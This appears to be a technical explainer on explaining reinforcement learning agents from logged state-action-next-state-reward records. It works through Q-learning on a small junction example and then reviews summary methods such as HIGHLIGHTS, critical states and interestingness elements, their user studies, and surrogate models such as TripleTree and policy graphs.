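# Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents from Their Records of State, Action, Next State and Reward

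## What a transition record holds and what an explanation asks of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers have used it to play video games, steer robots and adjust the behaviour of large language models. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A *transition record* stores the state *s*, action *a*, next state *s′* and reward *r* from one step. A training run can easily produce millions of these records.

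Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the behaviour of such agents understandable to people, and many of its methods work from transition records. Some pick out a few informative moments, some fit a simpler model to what the agent did, and others try to trace a decision back to the experience behind it. These methods are needed because a trained agent explains little by itself. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it has only a rule for choosing actions and, at most, numbers that rank one action above another. These don't show how the ranking came about. Delayed rewards make explanation harder, because learning passes a reward back to the steps that led up to it, and a step that mattered a great deal may have earned nothing when it happened.

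### The decision process and the Q-value

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of arriving in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In most applications the agent knows neither $P$ nor $R$ and has only samples to work from. A transition record is one sample of both.

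A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be a table in a small problem, but in a large one it is usually a neural network, which causes much of the difficulty in explaining the agent. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from some step onwards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps later counts as 8.1, and at $\gamma = 1$ it counts in full.

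The value of an action in a state is the return that follows on average if the agent takes that action and then keeps to its policy. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), a study of how stored records affect learning, defines it in the same way. Written out with the return from above, it is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\big|\; \text{first } a \text{ in } s, \text{ then } \pi\,\big].$$

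The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected value, an average weighted by probability. "Expected" is a statistical term and doesn't imply that the agent foresees anything. The agent doesn't know the true average and has only an estimate, which it keeps revising. From here on, *Q-value* means that estimate.

Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins published in 1989, revises the estimate one record at a time. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, call the record an "experience tuple" (they put the reward before the next state, but the contents are the same) and give this rule:

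$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

The update adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The learning rate $\alpha$, or step size, sets how far it moves. If the episode ends at $s'$, no more reward can follow, so the maximum counts as 0.

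According to the same survey, these estimates converge to the values of the best possible policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. Under those conditions, the agent's behavior while gathering records does not affect the final values. Real training stops long before convergence, so the Q-values to be explained also depend on which records the agent collected, how often and when.

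### Three episodes at a junction

For example, in an invented log of three episodes, an agent starts at a junction J, where it can take "ledge" to E or "detour" to D. Both moves earn a reward of 0. The only action at E or D is "on", which ends the episode. In episode 1, the agent takes the detour and finishes with +6. In episode 2, it takes the ledge and finishes with +10. In episode 3, it takes the ledge again, falls, and finishes with −10.

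The learning rate is 0.5 and all values start at 0. The agent does not discount rewards, which does no harm because every episode ends after two steps. It updates its values from the last step of each episode to the first, so the final reward reaches J within the same episode.

| Update | Record (s, a, s′, r) | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Episode 1: (D, on, end, +6) | 0 + 0.5 × (6 − 0) | Q(D, on) = 3 |
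| 2 | Episode 1: (J, detour, D, 0) | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 3 − 0) | Q(J, detour) = 1.5 |
| 3 | Episode 2: (E, on, end, +10) | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) | Q(E, on) = 5 |
| 4 | Episode 2: (J, ledge, E, 0) | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 5 − 0) | Q(J, ledge) = 2.5 |
| 5 | Episode 3: (E, on, end, −10) | 5 + 0.5 × (−10 − 5) | Q(E, on) = −2.5 |
| 6 | Episode 3: (J, ledge, E, 0) | 2.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 2.5 − 2.5) | Q(J, ledge) = 0 |

At the end Q(J, detour) = 1.5 and Q(J, ledge) = 0. An agent that goes by the higher value takes the detour.

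Even with only six records, the Q-values can be misread. The value of the detour is 1.5, although the one episode that went that way returned 6, because a single pass moved the estimate only part of the distance. The average result at E is 0 after +10 and −10, but Q(E, on) is −2.5 because the more recent result weighs twice as much as the one before it. The ledge has a value of 0, which the table would also show for an action the agent had never tried, so someone who has the Q-values but not the log cannot tell whether the ledge led to one good and one bad result or was never explored.

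### Training logs, replay buffers and deployment logs

A *training log* holds the records that the agent learned from, ideally in the order it used them. The table above is an example. *XLand-100B* (2024), a large public dataset of agents learning tasks in small grid worlds, contains such logs, which it calls "learning histories", with a state, an action, a reward and an end-of-episode flag for each step.

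A *deployment log* records what a trained agent did in use, and the agent did not learn from those records. For example, the recommendations logged in *RL4RS* (2021), a dataset from a real recommender system, are a deployment log for the system that made them. If a second agent trains on the same file, the file is that agent's training log. The distinction matters because a deployment log can show an agent repeatedly behaving in some way without containing any record that led it to behave that way.

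A *replay buffer* is a store of records that the learning algorithm samples from during training and usually overwrites with new ones. A copy of the buffer from the end of training is a poor substitute for a training log. The records that shaped the early policy may be gone, and the copy doesn't show how many times the algorithm drew the ones that remain. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, keeps records for even less time. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its cycle: the current policy fills a buffer, the algorithm trains on that buffer, and the next round begins with fresh records. The paper also stresses that a record changes the policy, which then determines which records come next. Any explanation from a training log has to deal with this circularity.

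Whichever kind of log it is, four fields per step are seldom enough. One important addition is the end-of-episode flag. Minari, a software library for sharing reinforcement learning datasets, stores two of them: one for termination, when the task itself is over, and one for truncation, when something external such as a time limit cuts the episode short. It keeps them separate because confusing the two biases the value estimates (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, *Minari*, 2026). In the example, suppose that just after episode 2, with Q(E, on) at 5 and Q(J, ledge) at 2.5, a time limit had stopped a further episode at E. The agent could still have continued from there, so the correct update for the ledge is 2.5 + 0.5 × (5 − 2.5) = 3.75. Software that treats the cut-off as a termination uses 0 instead of 5 and gets 1.25, which is below the detour's 1.5, so the agent would choose the detour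 instead of the ledge. *XLand-100B* has a single flag for both cases, so a reader has to use other information to work out which one applies.

Another common addition is the probability with which the agent chose its action, and *RL4RS* includes it. In episode 2 the agent was exploring when it took the ledge, since its values were 1.5 for the detour and 0 for the ledge. Under a common scheme, the agent picks at random with a small probability, say 0.1, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. The ledge then had a probability of 0.05 in episode 2 and 0.95 in episode 3, when its value had risen to 2.5. The bare record is (J, ledge, E, 0) in both episodes, so anyone who looks for the agent's reasons in episode 2 without the probability will not see that the choice was random.

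PPO implementations typically add the agent's value estimate for the state at the time, and an *advantage* estimate, which measures how much better the action seemed than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Hu and colleagues treat the full record (state, action, reward, log-probability, value, advantage) as the unit of analysis. Estimates need to be stored because they change as the agent learns. The Q-value of the ledge was 0, then 2.5, then 0 again, and a reader can explain why the agent returned to the ledge in episode 3 only if the log kept the 2.5. The step size belongs in the log too, since nobody can recompute the table above without knowing that $\alpha$ was 0.5.

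The four basic fields also lack event labels. All three episodes end in the same state, "end", and the word "fall" appears in none of the fields, so a reader who sees −10 has to guess what happened. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) deals with this by translating states and actions into concepts that a user can understand, for instance with classifiers that detect whether the agent is next to a trap. This translation is needed even more when the state itself is unreadable. *RL4RS*, for example, can describe the situation at each step as a list of 256 numbers from inside a neural network.

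Some of the information an explainer needs is about the environment and does not fit into any single step. Younis and colleagues store the environment's specification, the random seeds and the required software versions with each dataset, because a changed time limit or a different simulator version can make two sets of results incomparable without any visible sign in the transitions. Field descriptions can also be wrong. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation tasks that require memory, warns that the reward description in its released files, copied from a template, gives a reward of 1 on the final step of a demonstration, whereas the stored rewards vary from step to step. The discount field is always 1.0, so it carries no information. An auditor who trusted the descriptions would misread the log before applying any method of explanation.

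### Four meanings of "the agent's reason"

The question "Why does the agent take the detour at J?" can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

The question may be which past experience shaped the choice. The fall in episode 3 is the obvious candidate, since the ledge led by 2.5 to 1.5 before it and trailed by 0 to 1.5 after it. A training log is directly relevant here, but establishing what the agent would have learned without the fall requires a recomputation, which a later section carries out.

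Someone else may want to know what outcome the agent expected. The table gives only 1.5, an amount of reward that no episode produced and that doesn't identify an event such as a fall or a safe arrival. Researchers have to build something extra to answer this question. The method in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* simulates the consequences of an action and describes them in the user's concepts. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes additional models that track how strongly each source of reward affects a state, information that the policy itself has merged into one number.

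A third person may want to know what goal the agent is pursuing. The six records are consistent with the goal of avoiding a fall, but they are also consistent with other goals, so the log does not identify which one the agent is pursuing. Sequeira and Gervasio list identifying current goals among the things that a reinforcement learning agent cannot do for itself.

Finally, an engineer may ask what computation produced the action. In the example, the complete answer is that 1.5 is larger than 0, which hardly anyone would find satisfying. For a neural network, the answer lies in the weights and the activations they produce, and transition records contain neither. Researchers use saliency maps to investigate this computation through its input, by highlighting the parts of an image to which the agent's choice is most sensitive.

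People often mix different kinds of claims in everyday explanations without noticing. For example, "It takes the detour because it is afraid of falling again" makes claims about the agent's history, the outcome it expects and its goal. The log supports only the claim about history, which still needs to be checked.

### Kinds of explanation, and when one is faithful

A *post hoc* explanation is produced after the agent has learned or acted, rather than built into how the agent decides. An explanation is *intrinsic* if the policy itself is readable, like a short set of rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) also makes the usual distinction by scope. A *local* explanation accounts for one choice of action, such as "At J the ledge has the lower value", and a *global* one describes the policy as a whole, such as "The agent avoids risky routes". That global claim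 goes far beyond the evidence here, which is three episodes and a single state with any choice in it.

A *contrastive* question has the form "why action A rather than action B?", and it has an answer only if B was available. "Why the detour rather than the ledge?" can be answered by the gap between 1.5 and 0, but "why the detour rather than waiting at J?" has no answer because waiting was not an available action. A log can be used to check this only if it lists the available actions, as *RL4RS* does.

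*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the behaviour, rather than merely sounding right. The nearest established term is fidelity, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines as how faithful the explanation is to the model's true prediction. This is a somewhat weaker requirement if it means only agreement on outputs, because a wrong account can still predict the right action. For example, the claim that this agent avoids any route on which it has ever fallen correctly predicts the detour at J. But if the agent, while exploring in a fourth episode, crosses the ledge safely for +10, Q(E, on) rises from −2.5 to 3.75 and Q(J, ledge) from 0 to 1.875, which exceeds the detour's 1.5. The agent then goes back to the ledge despite its earlier fall, so the claim was wrong about why it took the detour.

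Milani and colleagues caution against post hoc rationalisations that are plausible but not valid. These can raise people's trust in an agent without giving them an accurate account of how it decides. Records help because claims about the agent can be checked against them, but people can still invent plausible explanations for what a log contains.

The literature has no separate category for explanation from records. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by what they explain: 176 works address the policy as a whole, 90 address single actions, and only 13 address a sequence of steps. Methods that use records appear in all three groups and include summaries composed of recorded sequences and readable models that imitate the agent. Milani and colleagues come closer with a class for explanations through the learning process, but they list only two papers, in a sample of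 49, that identify the individual training records behind a learned behaviour. Work on identifying these records is even more recent for agents that gather their own data as they learn. Hu and colleagues describe their study, which covers a single round of training, as the first on such agents, and *RL-IF* (2026) extends the analysis over many rounds.

The evidence that any of these explanations work is limited for the number of papers published. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with another method's, and 55 test theirs on users.

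## Summaries of behaviour drawn from the log

A log of a million transition records is too long for a person to read. Summary methods usually count the records, select a few moments and show them to a viewer, often as short video clips. Viewers have time for only a handful of clips, so what they learn about the agent depends mostly on the rule that selects them.

### Counts and the moments they point to

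Sequeira and Gervasio build their selection rules on three counts: $n(s)$, how often the agent visited state $s$; $n(s,a)$, how often it took action $a$ there; and $n(s,a,s')$, how often state $s'$ came next. Division gives an estimate of the transition probability:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

The counts for the junction log fit in a small table. The last column gives the average return that followed each action. The framework doesn't include this average, but anyone can calculate it from the log.

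| State and action | Times taken | Next state | Estimated probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, ledge | 2 | E | 2/2 = 1 | (10 − 10)/2 = 0 |
| J, detour | 1 | D | 1/1 = 1 | 6 |
| E, on | 2 | end | 2/2 = 1 | (10 − 10)/2 = 0 |
| D, on | 1 | end | 1/1 = 1 | 6 |

Every estimated probability is 1, even for the step from E. The agent crossed safely once and fell once on that step, but the log records the same next state for both outcomes. The fall doesn't show in the ledge's average of 0 either.

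Sequeira and Gervasio use the term *interestingness elements* for the properties that might make a moment worth showing. The simplest is frequency. Frequent situations show typical behaviour, but rare ones are harder to interpret, because the agent may not have explored them properly or may have learned to avoid them after a very bad outcome. A high count in a training log doesn't show a preference. For example, this agent took the ledge twice and the detour once, but it now prefers the detour.

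*Execution certainty* concerns how evenly the agent spread its choices over the $N$ actions in a state. The measure is a normalised entropy,

$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \hat\pi(a \mid s), \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},$$

which is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it took all actions equally often. At J the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 0.92, so J counts as a very uncertain state. Yet an agent that goes by the higher Q-value now takes the detour every time, and the same formula applied to its current policy gives 0. Sequeira and Gervasio chose the historical version on purpose, because it preserves traces of situations that were hard to learn. Anyone who watches a clip labelled "uncertain" needs to know which version the label refers to.

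The *transition value* element uses $V(s)$, the highest Q-value in a state. A state is a local maximum if its value is at least as high as that of every state observed to follow it, and a local minimum if its value is no higher than any of theirs. With "end" at 0, D is a maximum (3) and E is a minimum (−2.5). The label on E depends on the order of the safe crossing and the fall. If the fall had come first, the same updates would have left E at +2.5 and made it a maximum. The counts, the average returns and both Q-values at J would not have changed.

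The last element is a *sequence*, a likely path from a minimum to a maximum. Sequeira and Gervasio find it by searching a graph of the observed transitions, so that a viewer can watch the agent recover from a difficult situation. The junction log has no such path because no series of recorded transitions leads from E to D.

### States where the choice of action matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, had already proposed a rule that looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. They score the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

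$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

At J the score is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. At D and E it is 0, because the agent has only one action there. The rule therefore selects the junction and omits the place where the agent fell. This is reasonable if the question is about decisions, but it doesn't help explain danger.

An auditor needs the agent's Q-values as well as the four basic fields to compute this score. Errors in these values also affect the score. Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important.

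The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the trained agent in simulation, scores the importance of each state the agent visits, and keeps clips around the highest-scoring states. In the experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 states, taken from 50 simulated games. Important states often resemble one another, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher.

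These simulated runs amount to a deployment log. If the junction agent always takes the action with the higher value, every run would be the same: J, detour, D, end, +6. A summary of those runs would leave out the ledge and the fall.

Actions the agent would never take can also distort the gap. Suppose J had a third action, a jump into a ravine, with a Q-value of −100. The importance of J would rise from 1.5 to 101.5, even though the choice between ledge and detour would be unchanged. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value instead of the lowest and call a state *critical* if the difference exceeds a threshold. With that formula the ravine still raises the score, but only from 0.75 to about 34.

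Huang and colleagues also give a definition that needs only the policy, in which a state is critical if the agent's choice there is far from random. This definition fails for an agent that always takes its top action, because every state then counts as critical. They avoid the problem by using the soft actor-critic algorithm, which trains the agent to act as randomly as it can while still earning high reward.

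A Q-value also covers only a single deviation, after which the agent returns to its policy. The agent can recover immediately in some environments but not in others, so the effect of the deviation depends on the domain, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) points out.

### Counting successes

Q-values mean little to most people. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, replace them with a probability of success that comes straight from the logged episodes. Their *memory-based* method stores the state-action pairs of each episode. It counts how often the agent took each action in each state, $T_t(s,a)$, and how many of those occasions belonged to an episode that reached the goal, $T_s(s,a)$. The probability of success is

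$$P_s(s,a) = \frac{T_s(s,a)}{T_t(s,a)}.$$

If success at the junction means finishing with a positive reward, the probability of success is 1/2 for the ledge and 1/1 for the detour. If only +10 counts as success, the ledge stays at 1/2 but the detour falls to 0, so whoever chooses the definition can change which route the explanation presents as more likely to succeed.

Cruz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a floor of six rooms to reach a table. After 50 episodes, the probability of success from the first room was 48% for going left, 70% for going right and 64% for staying put. They suggest that the robot could then tell a user that it went right because that action was the most likely to succeed. By episode 300 the three probabilities had converged, as expected with two symmetrical routes to the table.

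The word "because" is misleading, since the robot chooses by its Q-values and not by the success probabilities. The action with the highest Q-value often has the highest success probability too, but not always. For example, a safe crossing in a fourth episode would make the junction agent choose the ledge again, as shown earlier. The ledge would then have a success rate of 2/3 and an average return of 3.33, compared with 1/1 and 6 for the detour, so the agent would choose the ledge even though the detour was better on both measures.

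Memory is also a practical obstacle, because the stored record grows with every episode. Cruz and colleagues offer two substitutes that need less memory: a second table of success estimates that the agent learns alongside its Q-values, and a formula that converts a Q-value directly into a probability of success. In the room task, both gave figures close to the memory-based ones. They also applied the formula to a robot arm that sorts objects from camera images and got, for example, 59% for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. The memory-based method was not feasible there, so they had no counts to check these percentages against.

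### Ranking whole trajectories

Short clips break behaviour into fragments. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, a paper from December 2025, rank complete trajectories. They take the gap between the best and worst Q-values in each state, $\Delta Q(s)$, multiply it by a second factor $R(s,a)$ and average over the trajectory $\tau$:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Delta Q(s)\,R(s,a).$$

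They tried several versions of $R$. The best one measured closeness to the goal, using the value of the current state relative to that of the goal. From the top-ranked trajectories, they selected the one with the best outcome. At each state in it, they forbade the action the agent had taken and let the policy choose another and continue from there. If every alternative turned out worse, the comparison answered the question "Why this path and not another?"

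The trajectories came from agents at all stages of training on two standard control tasks. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the top five trajectories under the new score had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The top five under the Q-value gap alone had an average reward of 117, and all reached the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm, the new score's advantage was only about one step (68.8 against 70.0).

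These results are less impressive than they look, because the log already contains the rewards. Sorting the trajectories by return would also find the successful ones, without Q-values. The score also doesn't always distinguish success from failure. Episodes 2 and 3 of the junction log contain the same states and actions, so they get the same score, although one finished with +10 and the other with −10. Only the final selection by outcome would separate them.

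Clifford and colleagues concede that the method offers less insight when all the trajectories come from a fully trained agent, since most of them are then nearly identical in quality. This seriously limits the method's use for auditing deployed agents, because their logs normally consist of such trajectories. In those cases, they suggest looking for a few critical states within a single trajectory, which is close to what HIGHLIGHTS did in 2018.

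### What viewers learned from summaries

Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries with three agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first experiment, 40 participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Most of the advantage over random clips came from the comparison between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The opening clips misled participants in what should have been the easiest comparison, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on.

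A second experiment, with 48 participants, found that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people tell the two weakest agents apart but made no significant difference in the other comparisons. Participants' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment's middle comparison, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

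Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of omission by showing 72 participants sets of critical states from Pong, a simple video game of table tennis, with an error planted in some of the sets. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the agent making the wrong move, but not significantly when a critical state was missing, even though the gap implied that the agent would probably miss balls coming from above. A missing state is harder to notice than a wrong move because the viewer has to know what should have been there.

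Their second study used two driving policies of similar overall quality, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty participants saw either ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute drive or a random selection of states. They then said whether they would take over the steering in various situations. Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. But they took control from both policies less often than the other groups did, so the summaries also increased reliance on the worse policy.

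Sequeira and Gervasio ran the most detailed comparison of selection rules. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then a river by jumping on logs. The "optimized" agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves, and it reached level 2.0. The "fear-water" agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching the far side, and it never got past level 1.

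The researchers recruited 82 people online and kept the answers of 77. Each participant saw summaries from six of eleven selection rules, with the three agents shown side by side. Participants believed the players were human. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. Participants judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table compares their relative ratings of the three agents with the game results. A score of 0 means the two matched, and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

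| Moments shown | "Can reach advanced levels" | "Needs help" |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain only | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain only | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
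| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The main conclusion is that showing only good or only bad moments misleads viewers about an agent's ability. Clips of minima made people underestimate the optimized agent and believe that all three agents failed about equally. Clips of maxima or moments of certainty helped people rank the agents better, but their ratings of the high-vision agent's level were far from the level it reached. Frequent moments gave a perfect match on one question and the worst result on the other, and infrequent moments did almost the reverse. Summaries that mixed frequent and infrequent moments did well on both questions.

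Showing both maxima and minima did not always help, though. People who saw only maxima were almost exactly right about where the optimized agent needed practice (a mismatch of 0.01), while people who saw both were well off (0.47). Showing one moment of every kind gave poor results overall and the lowest confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people, and half of those clips showed rare or uncertain situations. The single sequence gave good results for its length, and the people who saw it were the most confident.

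### Whether a summary explains anything

Sequeira and Gervasio regard their summaries as material from which people can interpret an agent's behaviour, and they state in a footnote that the summaries are not explanations. They are right to be careful, as we can see by considering "Why does the agent take the detour at J?" in each of its four senses.

A summary of the training log can at most supply candidates for the past experience behind the agent's choice. The clips may include the fall, but none of these selection rules measures how the fall changed the Q-values. Success rates and average returns describe what happened in the log. The agent never held those estimates, so they don't show what outcome it expected.

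Summaries are no better at showing an agent's goals. Viewers of the fear-water agent thought it needed practice everywhere, but its difficulty was jumping onto the logs. The clips could not show them the penalty that caused this behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS comes closest to the computation behind an action because its score uses the same Q-values that the agent compares, but viewers see only the video.

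A summary describes what the agent does in the situations the log contains, so by itself it addresses none of the four senses. It can direct someone to a moment worth asking "why" about.

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) extends Sequeira and Gervasio's framework so that people can question a bot in a clone of Super Mario Bros. When a user asks why the bot didn't jump, for example, the system simulates both the jump and the action the bot took two seconds ahead and compares the rewards. In a test with 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, users diagnosed and repaired the bot's behaviour. The system also describes the estimated risk of a bad outcome in words, but this summary can mislead too, because it calls any probability up to 10% "impossible".

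## Simplified models fitted to the log

A summary shows a few recorded moments, and people must generalise from them. Researchers can also use the log to train a simpler model that people can read, called a *surrogate model* because people study it in place of the agent's neural network. Some surrogates imitate the agent's choices, while others describe how it moves between kinds of situation or predict what each action leads to. A surrogate gives an answer for any state, even one that no record covers, which makes it more flexible than a set of clips but also easier to trust too much.

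### Trees that divide up the states

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the speed is below 0.045, that ends in a prediction. Bewley and Lawry (2020) object in *TripleTree* that trees built to explain agents usually predict only the next action and ignore the rewards and the order of the records. Their own tree uses both, so it needs an ordered log of states, actions and rewards. Each state must consist of numbers with a plain meaning, such as position or speed. For each record, the algorithm calculates the return from that step onwards and the change in state between that step and the next.

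The algorithm starts with all the records in one group and looks for the question that splits them into the two most uniform groups. It scores each possible split on three kinds of uniformity:

$$Q^* = \theta_A\frac{Q^{(A)}}{I^{(A)}_{\text{root}}} + \theta_V\frac{Q^{(V)}}{I^{(V)}_{\text{root}}} + \theta_D\frac{Q^{(D)}}{I^{(D)}_{\text{root}}}.$$

The letters A, V and D stand for the action, the return (value) and the change in state (derivative). Each $Q$ on the right is the variation that the split removes, each $I_{\text{root}}$ is the variation in the whole log, and the weights $\theta$ set how much each kind of variation counts. The algorithm keeps splitting until it reaches a limit on the number of final groups, or *leaves*. Each leaf stores the most common action (or the average, if actions are continuous), the average return, the average change in state, and the probability of moving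 to each other leaf.

Suppose that two features describe each state in the junction log: whether the agent is past the junction, and whether it is on the ledge. To keep the example short, we leave out the change in state. A split on "past the junction" removes 64% of the variation in actions, compared with 32% for "on the ledge", so the tree separates J from D and E. A tree fitted only to actions would stop there, because the agent always goes "on" at both D and E. The returns are a reason to separate D and E, because they average 6 at D and 0 at E.

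The leaf for J contains one record of the detour and two of the ledge, so the tree predicts the ledge, which the agent no longer takes. Bewley and Lawry avoid this problem by collecting their data from policies that had finished training. The averages of 6 and 0 also come from the log, and they differ from the agent's own Q-values of 3 and −2.5.

To answer a "why" question, the method lists the boundaries of the leaf that contains the state. One of the test agents drives a car along a straight road with a wall at each end. In one state, the answer is that the car accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. For "why not left?", the method finds the smallest change in the state that would reach a leaf with that action, which here is an increase in speed to at least 0.045. Both answers describe the tree, so the agent itself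 may switch at a different speed if the tree doesn't follow it closely.

Bewley and Lawry also fitted a tree to 100,000 observations of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They chose a tree with 450 leaves, which still had prediction errors well above zero. Because the tree was too large to take in, they plotted two features at a time. Although the task is symmetrical, the plots showed that the agent approached more widely from the right, sometimes missed the landing zone and then had to shuffle along the ground. An engineer can check this finding against the recorded flights without relying on the tree.

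### Measuring fidelity

The usual test of a surrogate is its fidelity, here the share of steps on which it picks the same action as the agent:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s_i) = a_i\big].$$

The term in brackets counts 1 if the surrogate's action $\hat\pi(s_i)$ equals the agent's action $a_i$, and 0 otherwise.

A tree's fidelity score depends heavily on which steps are counted. The tree that predicts the ledge at J matches five of the six actions in the training log, or 83%, while a tree that predicts the detour matches four, or 67%. But the current agent takes the detour and then goes on, so the detour tree matches both of its actions and the ledge tree matches only one. Three of the six records come from states with a single available action, where any surrogate is bound to be right. A fidelity score therefore means little without the log it came from and the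 score of a trivial rule on the same log.

### Graphs of abstract states

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with outdated choices by discarding them. Their algorithm takes the current policy, the agent's value estimates and a set of transition records, and it drops every record whose action differs from what the policy would now do. It then groups the remaining records by action and splits each group on the features that matter most to the value estimates. For a feature $f$ that is either absent (0) or present (1), the importance is the size of

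$$I_f = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}},$$

where $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are their shares of the group. When no feature's importance exceeds a threshold, the splitting stops. Each group becomes a node, called an *abstract state*, and the arrows between nodes carry the proportion of records that went that way.

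On the junction log, the algorithm drops both records of the agent taking the ledge from J. The records at D and E start in the same group because they have the same action. The feature "on the ledge" has an importance of (3 + 2.5) × √(1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 2.6. Topin and Veloso set their threshold at the smallest gap between the best and second-best action, which is 1.5 here. The importance exceeds this, so the group splits. The finished graph runs from J to D to the end, and it includes E but has no arrow leading to it. The graph accurately shows what the agent does now, but it is useless for answering "why not the ledge?".

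Topin and Veloso tested the method on invented production tasks in which an agent makes an item out of other items. A task with 15 items has 32,768 possible states. When the records covered only 10% of the states in which the agent still had something to do, the graph was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered in a given state, and at 80% coverage it was right 98.7% of the time. These are good results, but the policies came from value iteration, a planning method that calculates the best policy from full knowledge of the task. A trained neural network's policy may be less orderly.

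The graphs also predicted the agent's later actions. The predictions were consistently correct in tasks without randomness, but in tasks with randomness they became less accurate with each further step. Small errors add up because the graph treats all the states in a node as interchangeable and predicts the next node from the current one alone.

The nodes in these graphs have no readable names. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) introduces CAPS, a system that adds them. CAPS records at most 500 steps of the trained agent and groups similar states with a clustering algorithm. It chooses the number of groups by balancing the graph's accuracy against its size. People supply short descriptions, such as "at the bottom" or "moving right slowly", and CAPS attaches a description to a node if it is true of a large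 enough share of the node's states.

One of the tasks is Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. In the CAPS graph, a car that is high on the left slope and moving slowly left never accelerates, has about 47 steps to go and has no risk of failure. The risk figure comes from a separate neural network that needs around 100,000 samples, not from the 500 recorded steps, so part of the explanation depends on a model that people can't interpret.

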